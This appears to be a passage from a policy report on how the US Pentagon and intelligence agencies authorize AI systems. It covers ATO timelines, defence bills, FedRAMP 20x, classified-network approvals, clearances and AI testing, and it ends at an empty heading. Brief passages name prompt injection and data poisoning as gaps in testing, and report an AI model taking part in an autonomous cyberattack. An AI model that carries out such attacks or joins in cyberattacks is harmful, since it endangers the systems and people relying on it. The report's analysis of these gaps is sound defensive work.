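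The timelines are narrow. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that they apply to "activities performed by authorizing officials" on cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. They may therefore exclude the months spent finding an official and the software on the swarm's drones. The House draft set no limit and left the choice to the Pentagon's chief information officer. If the final law kept that approach, the Pentagon also decides how strict the timelines are. An official under a deadline could also reject a file quickly or return it as incomplete.

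The Pentagon is testing AI agents that write compliance documents. According to GovCIO Media, Stanley said that generative AI could do much of the work that now requires people to type long documents, but gave no results. For the swarm, such an agent could shorten the implementation step and rewrite the Air Force file in the Army's format, but it could not give the manager a login or persuade a busy official to take the case. If every program produces files faster and the number of officials stays the same, the queue could grow.

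AI-written files may also make the official's judgment harder, because officials with little time often treat a complete, familiar-looking file as a sign that a program takes security seriously. AI can produce such a file for a careless program as easily as for a careful one. The pilots will therefore need to measure both how many hours the documents take and whether assessors still find real weaknesses.

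Two changes since Carroll's August brief could help assessors evaluate AI systems. Under the Pentagon's September software instruction, teams must record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and include this record in a package of security evidence. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must also approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety. The records could leave assessors with fewer questions to ask, but the human reviews could slow teams that release AI-written code many times a day.

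*Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November a senior Pentagon official described plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for cybersecurity staff. This addresses the problem of the assessor who does not understand the drone swarm's AI, though a general course would not make that person an expert on the model that steers the drones.

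Carroll's claim is strongest for continuous authorization and for the search for an official, which none of these reforms directly shortens. It is weaker for the steps in between, where critical controls and automated documents could help a new company at least as much as an experienced contractor, because the newcomer has more to learn. The match between reforms and steps is also Carroll's own reading of what each reform is supposed to do, since there are no approval times to test it against.

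The swarm is also an especially hard case because it combines a new vendor, three services, raw intelligence that requires a separate approval, and software that must run outside the cloud. A new tool for summarising documents on an approved platform has few of these problems. For many AI products, fitting an existing platform may matter more than whether the company has worked with the Pentagon before.

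### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may go further in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress had not settled the final text by early December, so the provisions below could still change or disappear.

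A House subcommittee draft from May would turn the 30-day goal in the January AI memo into a legal objective. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct the Pentagon's AI office to create a process for deploying AI systems within 30 days of their public availability. The office would reuse earlier security evidence, measure how long evaluation, authorization, deployment and updates take, and report to Congress each year from fiscal 2027 to 2030. Those reports could be the first regular official figures on how quickly the Pentagon approves AI.

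The 30-day objective applies only to central platforms that serve several parts of the department. GenAI.mil appears to qualify, but the draft's definition excludes platforms for a single program or mission. If the swarm's manager ran its software on its own system, the objective would not apply, and the delays would not appear in the reports.

The Senate committee's bill would do more for a program like the swarm. By 1 October 2027, the Pentagon's chief information officer would have to require machine-readable Risk Management Framework documents and list those that programs must provide, according to PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary by a bill-tracking service. The services would have until 1 December 2027 to issue their own guidance, and the Pentagon until 1 October 2028 to upgrade its central system to accept and share the data. Carroll recommends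 such a common format because the Army's software could then read the Air Force's file without anyone retyping it.

The same bill would also require contractors that use AI to submit a machine-readable list of the AI's components before they receive a contract, and to report changes within 48 hours. This could become a constant task for a company that updates its model every week. But the swarm's manager would know before signing the contract which documents the official expected, and might not lose months over a missing one.

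## Cloud security approval for unclassified work

An office chatbot avoids many of the drone swarm's problems because it runs in a provider's data centre and every agency uses much the same service. The government can therefore check its security once and share the results. FedRAMP has done this for unclassified cloud services since 2011. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Before FedRAMP, each agency checked services for itself and sometimes read the same federal rules differently, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. An agency can now reuse FedRAMP's file, but it must still grant its own ATO.

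### The older route

FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the national catalogue of controls. A company first needs a sponsor, an agency willing to review the service and authorize it for its own use. The company writes a package explaining how it meets each control and hires an outside assessor to check it. After the agency grants its ATO, the package joins FedRAMP's queue for a final review.

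Sponsors are hard to find because the sponsor does much of the work and other agencies then benefit without contributing. In 2024 an industry group complained that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

By mid-2024 FedRAMP had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, averaging under 50 a year over the last five (FedRAMP, 2025). More than 75 services that already had an agency's approval were waiting for the final review, which alone took more than a year and sometimes nearly two (FedRAMP, 2025). A new company that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

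A provider also needed an agency's approval for any significant change to its service. A software trade association said in 2023 that this approval often took 4 to 12 months. An AI company could release several new models in that time.

### How the review time fell

FedRAMP made the backlog its top priority in December 2024 and moved nearly all its staff onto it. Its board also narrowed the final review from trying to eliminate all risk to checking whether agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. The typical review took less than five weeks by July 2025 and less than 30 days by the end of September.

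FedRAMP authorized 144 services in fiscal 2025, about three times its earlier yearly average. Of these, 131 came through the older route and 13 through the new one, FedRAMP 20x. Most of the increase therefore came from extra staff time and a narrower review, and little came from automation.

The 30 days start when FedRAMP receives the finished package, so they exclude the time a company spends finding a sponsor, writing the package and working with its assessor. A company may save a year or more on the final review, but the whole process still takes much longer than a month.

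### What FedRAMP 20x changes

Under 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, a company can now apply directly to FedRAMP without a sponsor. The company also writes fewer long descriptions and instead has to meet Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP describes as summaries of the security capabilities it expects, each matched to controls in the national catalogue.

The company mainly uses automated checks to show that it meets an indicator. Under 20x, it might run a daily script that looks for accounts without a second login step, and publish the results in a format that agencies' software can read. On the older route, it might instead write a page about how its staff log in. An outside assessor examines the checks and the evidence. Services at the middle level of sensitivity need at least two automated methods for each indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform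 as Class C Certified* (2026).

FedRAMP also now lets providers make significant changes after notifying agencies, without waiting for approval, and it has been extending this option to the older route. This matters a lot for AI because FedRAMP's indicators cover the security of the cloud service, so agencies learn little from its approval about how a new model inside that service will behave. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026 through the ChatGPT service that FedRAMP had already authorized. One of those models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier.

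The first 20x pilot covered services for low-sensitivity data. FedRAMP received 26 submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025 and had authorized 12 by the end of September, according to its timeline. (Its account of the fiscal year gives 13 out of 27.) FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that reviewers had finished only 13 submissions by then, so nearly every service that got a full review passed, and the other submissions were still waiting. Reviewers may have let companies fix problems along the way, so the figures don't show whether the review was lenient.

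A second pilot, for moderately sensitive data, led to eight early authorizations from 14 submissions, the first of them on 6 March 2026. FedRAMP then renamed its levels as classes and opened the lower three to all applicants in August. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted the certifications on 3 November:

| Class | Older name | Open to all applicants | 20x certifications |
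|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready (entry level) | 3 August 2026 | 7 |
| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | 12, all from the pilots |
| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | 1 full, and about 14 from the pilots |
| D | High | Not yet | 0 |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic. A company can enter Class A with an ordinary commercial security audit, but FedRAMP (2026) requires it to start moving to Class B or higher within 12 months of getting a federal customer.

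The new route is behind schedule. In September 2025, FedRAMP planned to open the Low and Moderate levels by March 2026 and start a pilot for High by September 2026. The lower levels opened five months late, and FedRAMP has postponed the High pilot to January 2027, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a page by the security assessment firm Lazarus Alliance. The phase that includes the pilot will last until at least June 2027. The news site FedScoop reported that the older route will remain available until 11 June 2027. If FedRAMP also applies that date to High services, another delay could leave their providers temporarily unable to apply.

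### The priority track for conversational AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began to give priority to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions for a service:

- It has business features such as single sign-on and control over what each user can access.
- It keeps each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
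- At least five major agencies want it, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
- Its provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

Companies on this track get extra help from FedRAMP and can submit at any time. When GSA announced the track, it acknowledged that the work would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

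Three services had met the conditions by December 2025, according to a letter from FedRAMP's director (FedRAMP, 2025). Two were ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity. The third was probably Google's Gemini for Government, which received approval around the same time.

| Service | On the priority track | Low approval under 20x | Moderate approval under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 2 September 2025 | 9 January 2026 | Announced 27 April 2026 |
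| Gemini for Government | Probably by 10 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | None by early November 2026 |
| Perplexity Enterprise | By 19 November 2025 | 1 February 2026 | 28 October 2026 |

ChatGPT's approval took a little over four months, against a target of two. A government shutdown stopped FedRAMP from meeting companies for about six weeks of that time, but even excluding those weeks, approval took nearly three months.

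The first approvals also allowed little. Low approval under 20x covers information that an agency could release to the public anyway, according to Google Cloud. Staff who wanted to use ChatGPT on more sensitive files had to wait for the Moderate approval, which OpenAI (2026) announced almost eight months after the service joined the track. That is still far quicker than the older route, which takes two to three years. But a smaller company with less money and no special help from FedRAMP would probably wait longer than OpenAI did.

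It's hard to tell how many agencies were using these services at the time. Perplexity's listing showed three agency authorizations in early November 2026. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but that it lacked the data to show this. It had also stopped publishing counts of reuse in July, according to its website's change log (FedRAMP 2026).

### What the Pentagon adds

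For the Pentagon's impact levels 4 and 5, DISA can reuse FedRAMP's assessment when it decides on a provisional authorization, but it adds military requirements, such as rules on where the provider keeps the data and who may administer the system. Level 5 also requires stronger separation from the provider's other customers. FedRAMP's 30 days don't cover this extra review or the ATO and network connection that each military program still needs.

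Gemini for Government shows how an established cloud provider can shorten this path. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists it as approved at the High level, as part of the older Rev5 package for Google Cloud. Under 20x, the same product has only Low approval. The Pentagon can use it at level 4, but Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* (2026) tells customers to put all its resources in a folder they have configured for level 4 rules, so a unit can't simply open an ordinary Gemini account.

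A new AI company without its own approved cloud can't add a product to an existing package in this way. It could build on another company's cloud, or apply on its own through the older route. It can't get High approval through 20x until Class D opens.

The Pentagon's extra rules have gaps. They barred foreigners from the most sensitive data, but ProPublica found in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the government's cloud systems without telling the Pentagon. Microsoft said it monitored the work closely. It then stopped using those engineers on Pentagon systems.

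### Whether the faster review is rigorous enough

FedRAMP approved more services while its budget and staff shrank. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that its annual budget had fallen to $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and that it had about two dozen employees left. People who had worked there said it had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry.

GSA replied that FedRAMP had stronger oversight than before, and that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have the information to decide this themselves. White House guidance from 2024 had gone further, asking for an expert body that could test providers' claims. Leaving the decision to agencies makes sense if they study the file carefully, but ProPublica found that they often lack the staff to do so. In that case, the most thorough check may come from an assessor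 whom the provider pays.

ProPublica's main example is GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. FedRAMP began its review in 2020 and asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data. Over three years, it spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft without getting the detail it wanted. In 2024, a new team examined two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High that December, with conditions, largely because several agencies already relied on it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

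This is strong evidence against FedRAMP's old process, but weaker evidence against the new one, 20x. FedRAMP approved the product after almost five years of review, before 20x and the Trump administration's cuts. It found it hard to refuse because the Justice Department had already adopted the product, as the old process allowed, and other agencies had followed. 20x could reduce that pressure, since a company no longer needs an agency to adopt its product before FedRAMP reviews it.

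FedRAMP 20x does less about the assessors' conflict of interest. According to a former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get enough information about GCC High, though one of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Companies on the 20x route still normally hire their own assessors. For the three priority AI services, FedRAMP planned to do the assessor's work itself. This avoids having companies pay their own assessors, but one office then both assessed and approved products that the White House budget office wanted agencies to adopt quickly.

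Automated checks could make the review more rigorous in some ways. A script can test every account each day, while an assessor on the older route might look at a sample once a year. But a script detects only the problems it was written to find, and a badly written one may report a pass every time. Someone independent therefore has to examine the scripts closely. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply they needed to test. FedRAMP's counts and review times don't measure how many weaknesses reviewers miss. To find out, independent testers could attack a sample of services from each route and compare their findings with the original reviews.

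FedRAMP has become stricter with services it has already approved. In July 2026 it sent an emergency message to every certified provider to test whether they would reply. Providers of 652 services replied, and the ten services whose providers didn't reply faced losing their certification, according to FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP considers the monthly scans that most Rev5 services run insufficient, so new rules on finding and fixing security flaws apply from 7 December 2026. Providers that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

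## Approval for classified networks

Carroll points out that most military operational systems run in classified environments, which FedRAMP does not cover. An AI tool that helps plan operations or analyse intelligence will therefore usually have to run on a Secret or Top Secret network with no connection to the public internet. The developer can't offer it there as an ordinary online service, so someone has to carry the model in and rebuild the service on approved machines, in approved buildings, with cleared staff.

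### Running a model without the internet

A large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. To put them on an isolated network, staff copy them onto a drive or send them through a controlled transfer device, scan the files and install them on the network's servers.

They also have to build local substitutes for the online services that a commercial AI service typically relies on to log users in, check licences and fetch updates. Even routine maintenance can be awkward. In March, NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for protecting classified information, recorded a request for guidance on software licences and firmware updates when a system can't validate them online.

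For level 6, DISA requires dedicated cloud infrastructure in buildings approved for classified processing, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a site that republishes Pentagon security rules. If demand rises, the supplier can't move the work onto spare chips in its commercial data centres. The engineers who know the model best may lack clearances, and would then have to diagnose a fault from what a cleared colleague is allowed to tell them.

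### Level 6 and the Secret network

DISA grants provisional authorizations for level 6, as it does for levels 4 and 5. According to its *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025), the last steps begin when DISA drafts a recommendation. A security working group then comments on it, and an assessor reviews both before DISA's authorizing official decides. A military program can apply to connect to the service and seek its own ATO only after that decision.

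There seems to be no current official figure for how long approval for classified networks takes. DISA once said its cloud assessments usually took three months, according to an old report on the news site ExecutiveGov. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says the rules for level 6, intelligence systems and special access programs, which restrict especially sensitive military secrets, often delay new technology by 18 to 24 months. It also says its partners have cut preparation for commercial AI companies from over a year to a few months. AWS is promoting those partners' help, so it has a reason to emphasize both the delays and the time its partners save.

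DISA's catalogue lists Amazon's Secret Region as approved only for infrastructure, meaning rented computing and storage, while Amazon's level 5 cloud is also approved for platforms and finished software. An AI developer can therefore build on approved servers at the Secret level, but a ready-made model service may need further assessment.

### Why raw intelligence needs two authorizations

Carroll's drone swarm uses raw intelligence, which agencies usually classify as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). A person needs specific approval on top of a clearance to see SCI, because the material could reveal how an agency got it. Authority over SCI belongs to the chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, rather than to the Pentagon's chief information officer. The swarm therefore needs an ATO from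 an intelligence official as well as the military one.

This division also explains why military reforms don't speed up the second ATO. Federal law makes each agency responsible for its own security, so the Pentagon can change only its own process. Congress also exempted the intelligence officials from the new timelines it ordered for ATOs. Carroll thinks Congress or the White House budget office will probably have to step in. Some military officials hold authority from both chief information officers, so one person could make both decisions, but that person would still have to follow both sets of rules.

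ODNI's directive *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, which replaced a 2015 version, sets the rules for intelligence agencies. It covers any system that handles sensitive compartmented information, and any system, even an unclassified one, that an intelligence agency runs and funds mostly from the national intelligence budget. An official must approve each system separately on each network level and in each environment, so an agency that wants the same model on its unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks needs three approvals.

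ODNI requires agencies to use the Pentagon's security assessments as far as possible if the standards match, but the intelligence official can still order more tests. Agencies must also accept the authorization decisions that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest US allies in intelligence, make for their own systems that hold US intelligence at an equivalent level. On paper, US intelligence agencies therefore have less freedom to question these allies' decisions about their own systems than the Pentagon's decisions about American ones.

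Agencies have a practical reason to be cautious, because their networks are so closely connected that ODNI treats a risk accepted by one agency as accepted by all. If an official thinks another's decision creates too much risk, the intelligence chief information officer mediates and can make recommendations to the head of the agency. The directive sets no deadline for this process.

Still, Carroll argues that the intelligence process can be faster than the military one. Intelligence organisations are flatter, and a program deals with one authorising organisation and one process. The agencies also have to use shared computing services with stable funding, so a new tool can inherit more of its security from them. Some agencies already use software that monitors systems in real time and generates the compliance documents from the same data.

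This is plausible, but Carroll gives no times for either process. The advantage would also be greatest for a program that already works with the intelligence agencies. The swarm's manager can't look up the right official because the directories are on secure networks that outsiders can't enter, and a single chain of authority saves little time until the manager finds someone in it.

To reduce the duplication, ODNI has set up a shared repository of authorizations, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). ODNI (2026) also reported new policies on reciprocity with the Pentagon and joint use of classified commercial data centres, which it said had halved costs. Of these measures, the shared data centres may help AI suppliers most, since a supplier could install a model in one place for both intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, though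 it would still need both approvals.

### Clearing the company and its staff

A company needs a facility clearance before it can work with classified information. Despite the name, the clearance covers the company and the people who control it, while buildings need separate approval. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets contractors and their staff, processes clearance requests.

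A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide from a recruitment site for cleared workers. A government customer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. DCSA then asks for the ownership documents within 20 days and the senior managers' fingerprints and investigation requests within 45. DCSA publishes no average time for the whole process and says it can't give a timeline because there are too many variables.

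Many companies lose time at the start. DCSA receives about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, often because the ownership chart is wrong or the company explains its foreign contracts vaguely. An AI start-up with many investors could find this particularly difficult, because anyone who can influence major decisions counts as key management, including a silent investor with a veto on the board. DCSA decides which of these people need clearances. A company under foreign control is ineligible until it satisfies DCSA that it has dealt with the risk.

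A budget dispute can stop the process. During a lapse in funding, DCSA defers new facility clearances unless the contract supports work that may continue, according to its *NISP Notification*. Funding could lapse again when the current stopgap budget expires.

Personnel clearances have better figures. In September 2026, DCSA reported that contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site:

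| Phase | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Deciding whether to grant a security clearance now takes longer than the background investigation. In March, DCSA told NISPPAC that clearing its backlog of investigations had sent many finished cases to the staff who make the decisions. About 12,000 cases were then waiting for a decision, so faster investigations had mostly moved the backlog to the next stage.

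Other official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) put investigations at 60 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret, but counted only the fastest 90 percent and included government staff. All clearance data need some caution because GAO found that more than 60 percent of the fiscal 2024 data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete.

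The quickest solution is to hire people who already have clearances. The council reported that it takes about two days to accept a cleared person's move within the Pentagon. But few people have both a clearance and experience running frontier models, and AI companies have to compete for them. Contractors' staff also need a nomination and briefing before they can see SCI. An Air Force pilot program cut the time for that step by 60 to 80 percent, but as of March the Pentagon had only promised to promote it to the other services.

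### Secure rooms and the systems inside them

People must work with SCI in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room or building that keeps out intruders and eavesdroppers. The rules can require protection against TEMPEST risks, in which an enemy reconstructs data from the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

Contractors on NISPPAC said in March that accreditation of secure facilities takes 12 to 18 months, and blamed a large backlog at one unnamed accrediting organisation. These companies want faster approvals, so their figure may reflect the worst cases, and it is unclear whether it includes construction. They also complained that agencies interpret the TEMPEST rules differently and often don't accept one another's accreditations. If so, a second agency's approval would also be slow.

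Several measures could shorten the wait. Since January 2026, contractors that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, which are rooms where they can keep classified material outside a safe. Small companies and universities may be able to rent a share of someone else's secure computing through a pilot that Congress set up in 2025. A House bill summarised by Congress Docket would require the Pentagon to plan for work on security plans, construction and computer installation to proceed at the same time. At present, a company may have to finish one step before starting the next.

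A contractor's classified computer system needs its own authorization. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) told NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee, that this takes 64 days on average, against a limit of 90, and that it had authorized 548 systems since the fiscal year began in October. Official averages for security authorizations are rare, but this one covers systems at contractors' sites, many of which are probably simpler than an AI service for thousands of users. For shared classified infrastructure, the company must also meet several other offices' requirements before DCSA will start the authorization process.

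### Encryption and links between networks

When agencies encrypt data, they generally have to use hardware or software, called cryptographic modules, that NIST and its Canadian counterpart have validated. Some classified uses need separate approval from the National Security Agency.

The wait for validation of modules under the current standard reached 728 days in May 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In October 2025, Lawlor (2025), from a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process and estimated that about 15 people were working on them. The program hoped to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

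Two recent cases suggest that it missed the first target. An Amazon module spent at least 377 days in the process up to June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a public tracking record. It waited 329 days for a reviewer, and the review and corrections took another 48. Another sec-certs record shows an Intel module in the process for at least 341 days, including 250 in the queue. Two cases can't establish an average, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that the laboratory or the vendor can also cause delays. These times also leave out the laboratory testing that comes first. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months.

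An AI company can usually avoid this wait by using a module that someone else has already validated. The wait is a bigger problem for a cloud company that wants to install new chips or network cards with their own encryption, because validation could delay the hardware that the newest models need.

A cross-domain device passes data between networks with different classification levels, inspecting each file and letting through only what its rules allow. An AI service may need one to bring in news reports or software updates, which might contain malicious code. It may need another to send answers to users on a less classified network, and those answers might reveal secrets. Answers are especially hard to check because they are free text and can combine a secret fact with public ones in a new sentence.

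ODNI tells intelligence agencies to allow connections with other authorized systems that meet its standards, including Pentagon systems. It can require a security agreement for each connection. No public figure seems to exist for how long it takes to approve a cross-domain device, so a supplier should find out early whether its customer already operates a suitable one.

### Which approvals can overlap

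A new supplier that wants its own site for SCI work needs a sponsor to submit the request. If the company files its managers' investigation requests on day 45 and their Top Secret clearances take the average time, it could have its facility clearance after about nine months. The secure room takes another 12 to 18 months if the company has to wait for that clearance, and the computer system inside takes about two more. In sequence, these steps take up to 29 months. If the sponsor lets the company start on the room immediately, and accreditation takes only 12 months, the total falls to about 14 months.

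This range is rough because it mixes official averages with an industry estimate and leaves out construction delays, returned paperwork and the ATO for each mission. Interim clearances could shorten the wait. AWS's 18 to 24 months falls inside the range, which makes that claim more believable. A supplier that needs only Secret access could be much faster, and might be ready in nine or ten months with average clearances and a storage area it can approve itself.

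An established cloud company has already completed most of this process, so it mainly needs approval for the new service and then for each mission that uses it.

| Approval | Latest published time | New supplier with its own site | Established cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | No average | Comes first and depends on managers' clearances | Already has it |
| Personnel clearances | 243 days (Top Secret) or 197 (Secret) on average | Needs a sponsor; can hire cleared staff | Already has cleared staff |
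| Secure room | 12 to 18 months, according to contractors | Can overlap with clearances if the sponsor agrees | Needs one only to expand |
| Contractor's classified system | 64 days on average | Follows the room | Can often extend an existing system |
| Cryptographic module | At least 341 and 377 days in two cases | Can use a validated module | Can overlap, unless new hardware depends on it |
| Level 6 authorization | No current figure | Follows a working service | Can often extend an existing authorization |
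| Intelligence ATO | No figure | Can overlap with the military ATO | Can overlap with the military ATO |
| Cross-domain device | No figure | Can use the customer's or host's device | May already operate one |

The military and intelligence ATO processes could overlap, because both officials examine much the same system, but a program manager may choose to finish one first. Carroll's manager gets the Air Force ATO before approaching the intelligence agencies, hoping that they will accept the earlier work. This saves effort if they do, but otherwise approval takes as long as both processes combined.

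A new supplier's fastest route is probably to put its model on an established company's classified cloud. The host already has the buildings, servers and cleared staff, and may be able to install the model without the developer present. But the developer has to trust the host with weights that may be its most valuable property, and may learn little about how the model performs. The developer also depends on the host's timetable for new chips and services.

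### Replacing a model

An AI company can change the model in an approved unclassified service after notifying its government customers, but it needs permission before changing one on an isolated network. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that requires vendors to get the government's approval before modifying an AI system that troops depend on. The same rule bars vendors from disabling a system during a dispute.

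Staff then have to transfer and scan the new weights, install them and check that the tools connected to the old model still work. The new model may need more memory or newer chips than the site has. If users can't do without the service, the site also needs enough capacity to run both versions while staff test the replacement. The company could rent extra machines for a week on a commercial cloud, but someone may have to buy and install them on a classified one.

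The authorizing official must also decide whether the new model is a significant change. A continuous authorization could help, since the software around the model may stay the same. But an intelligence ATO is separate, and so is each network. A supplier that releases four models a year and serves one Secret and one Top Secret network has to carry out eight installations a year, and officials may have to review each one, in addition to any reviews by individual missions.

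Agencies can reduce this work by skipping versions, but their users then fall behind the commercial market. They can't safely skip security fixes, which have to enter through the same controlled transfers. Isolation does keep the official's approval accurate for longer, because a copy on an isolated network stays the same until someone replaces it, while a commercial provider can change or retire a model that its customers rely on.

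The Pentagon plans to offer more models at every classification level through GenAI.mil, which began with unclassified use, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). With each additional model and network, staff will have more versions to replace. If the January memo's 30-day goal applies to all of them, staff will have a month to transfer, install and approve each new version on every network.

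## Testing whether the AI works

An authority to operate (ATO) means an official has accepted a system's security risk, but not that the system's answers are right. A summarising tool could encrypt its data and log every user, yet leave out the most important sentence of an intelligence report. A drone's vision model could identify vehicles accurately while the drone sends its video over a link that an enemy can read.

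The Department of Defense has separate guidance for these two problems. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing. A third document covers cyber testing, according to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026).

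An enemy might hide instructions in a document that the model will read (prompt injection) or corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning). Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that neither the operational testing manual nor the security framework that Congress ordered requires testers to attack the model as a formal step. A model could therefore perform well in tests and still be easy for an enemy to fool.

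### How the Pentagon tests an AI system

The manual divides testing into three successive stages: the model alone, the model inside the larger system, and the whole system in operational use. For Carroll's drone swarm, testers might first measure how often the model recognises a vehicle in photographs. They would then check whether it still recognises vehicles using the drone's own camera and processor, and finally whether soldiers can complete a realistic mission with the swarm.

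The government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen. The test results support an "assurance case", a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. Trials in a desert, for example, might be weak evidence of how well the system works in snow.

Each military service runs these tests through its own organisations and decides how much evidence is enough. The services can differ on sample sizes, statistical methods and which attacks to try. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Congress has ordered a joint team to write a common assessment framework, but the framework isn't due until June 2027.

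There seems to be no public figure for how long it takes to test an AI system. The time depends heavily on how rare errors have to be and how long each trial takes. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A chatbot can answer 3,000 questions in an afternoon, if someone has already written the questions and the correct answers. Testing a drone to the same standard would take about 3,000 flights, unless the testers trust a simulator.

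These numbers also depend on the trials resembling real use. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a model or system may not correspond directly to how well it performs in operations.

### Why one test is not enough

CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a leaflet from the Pentagon's AI office, explains that nobody can test every operating condition and that many AI systems keep changing after soldiers get them. A new version of a model may fix one error and introduce another, so good results for the old version are only weak evidence about the new one. Even an unchanged model can perform worse if the enemy starts using different vehicles or camouflage.

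If a company releases a new model every three months and testing takes two, users get each version only a month before the next one comes out. The Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days would leave even less time for testing. Courtney says the ATO alone routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services, though there is no official baseline to check this against.

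Testers can save time by automatically running a private set of test questions on every version of the tool. They could then repeat the expensive field trials only when the results change or the tool gets a new use. They would have to keep the questions secret from the vendor, or the next model might learn the answers.

Courtney proposes matching the process to each tool's risk. Office tools would get automated certification in 72 hours, and analysis aids that another service has already certified would get a 15-day review. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would still need a full assurance case. The Barrier Removal Board can already waive some requirements, but Courtney considers it too reactive because it handles delays one at a time. The proposed deadlines are untested, and 72 hours would be realistic only if the testers had prepared their questions in advance.

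### What a security assessor can learn about a model

An ordinary security assessor can check who can log in to an AI system, whether the system encrypts its data, whether the software around the model has known flaws, and whether the installed system matches its description. These checks don't show how often the model is wrong or which inputs would mislead it.

An assessor would have to understand the model's training data, how the system runs the model, and where its answers change from one category to another to judge the model itself. Carroll argues that these skills have nothing in common with those needed to complete an ATO file. A good assessor would also need to know who is likely to attack the system and what its mission is, because a weakness that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another. Few people have all this knowledge, and the best hackers are rarely specialists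 in the approval process.

Carroll calls the usual result "compliance theater", meaning a completed checklist that misses the real risks. The methods range from a physical audit to a verbal approval over the phone.

Better training would help, but even an expert can't predict a model's mistakes by examining its weights. Courtney quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology as acknowledging that attacks on AI currently outnumber and overpower the available defences. Carroll proposes using AI agents to attack each system continuously, which could find more weaknesses than a two-week visit. But the agents would mainly test security, so someone would still have to check whether the system's answers are accurate.

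### The Army's battlefield prototype

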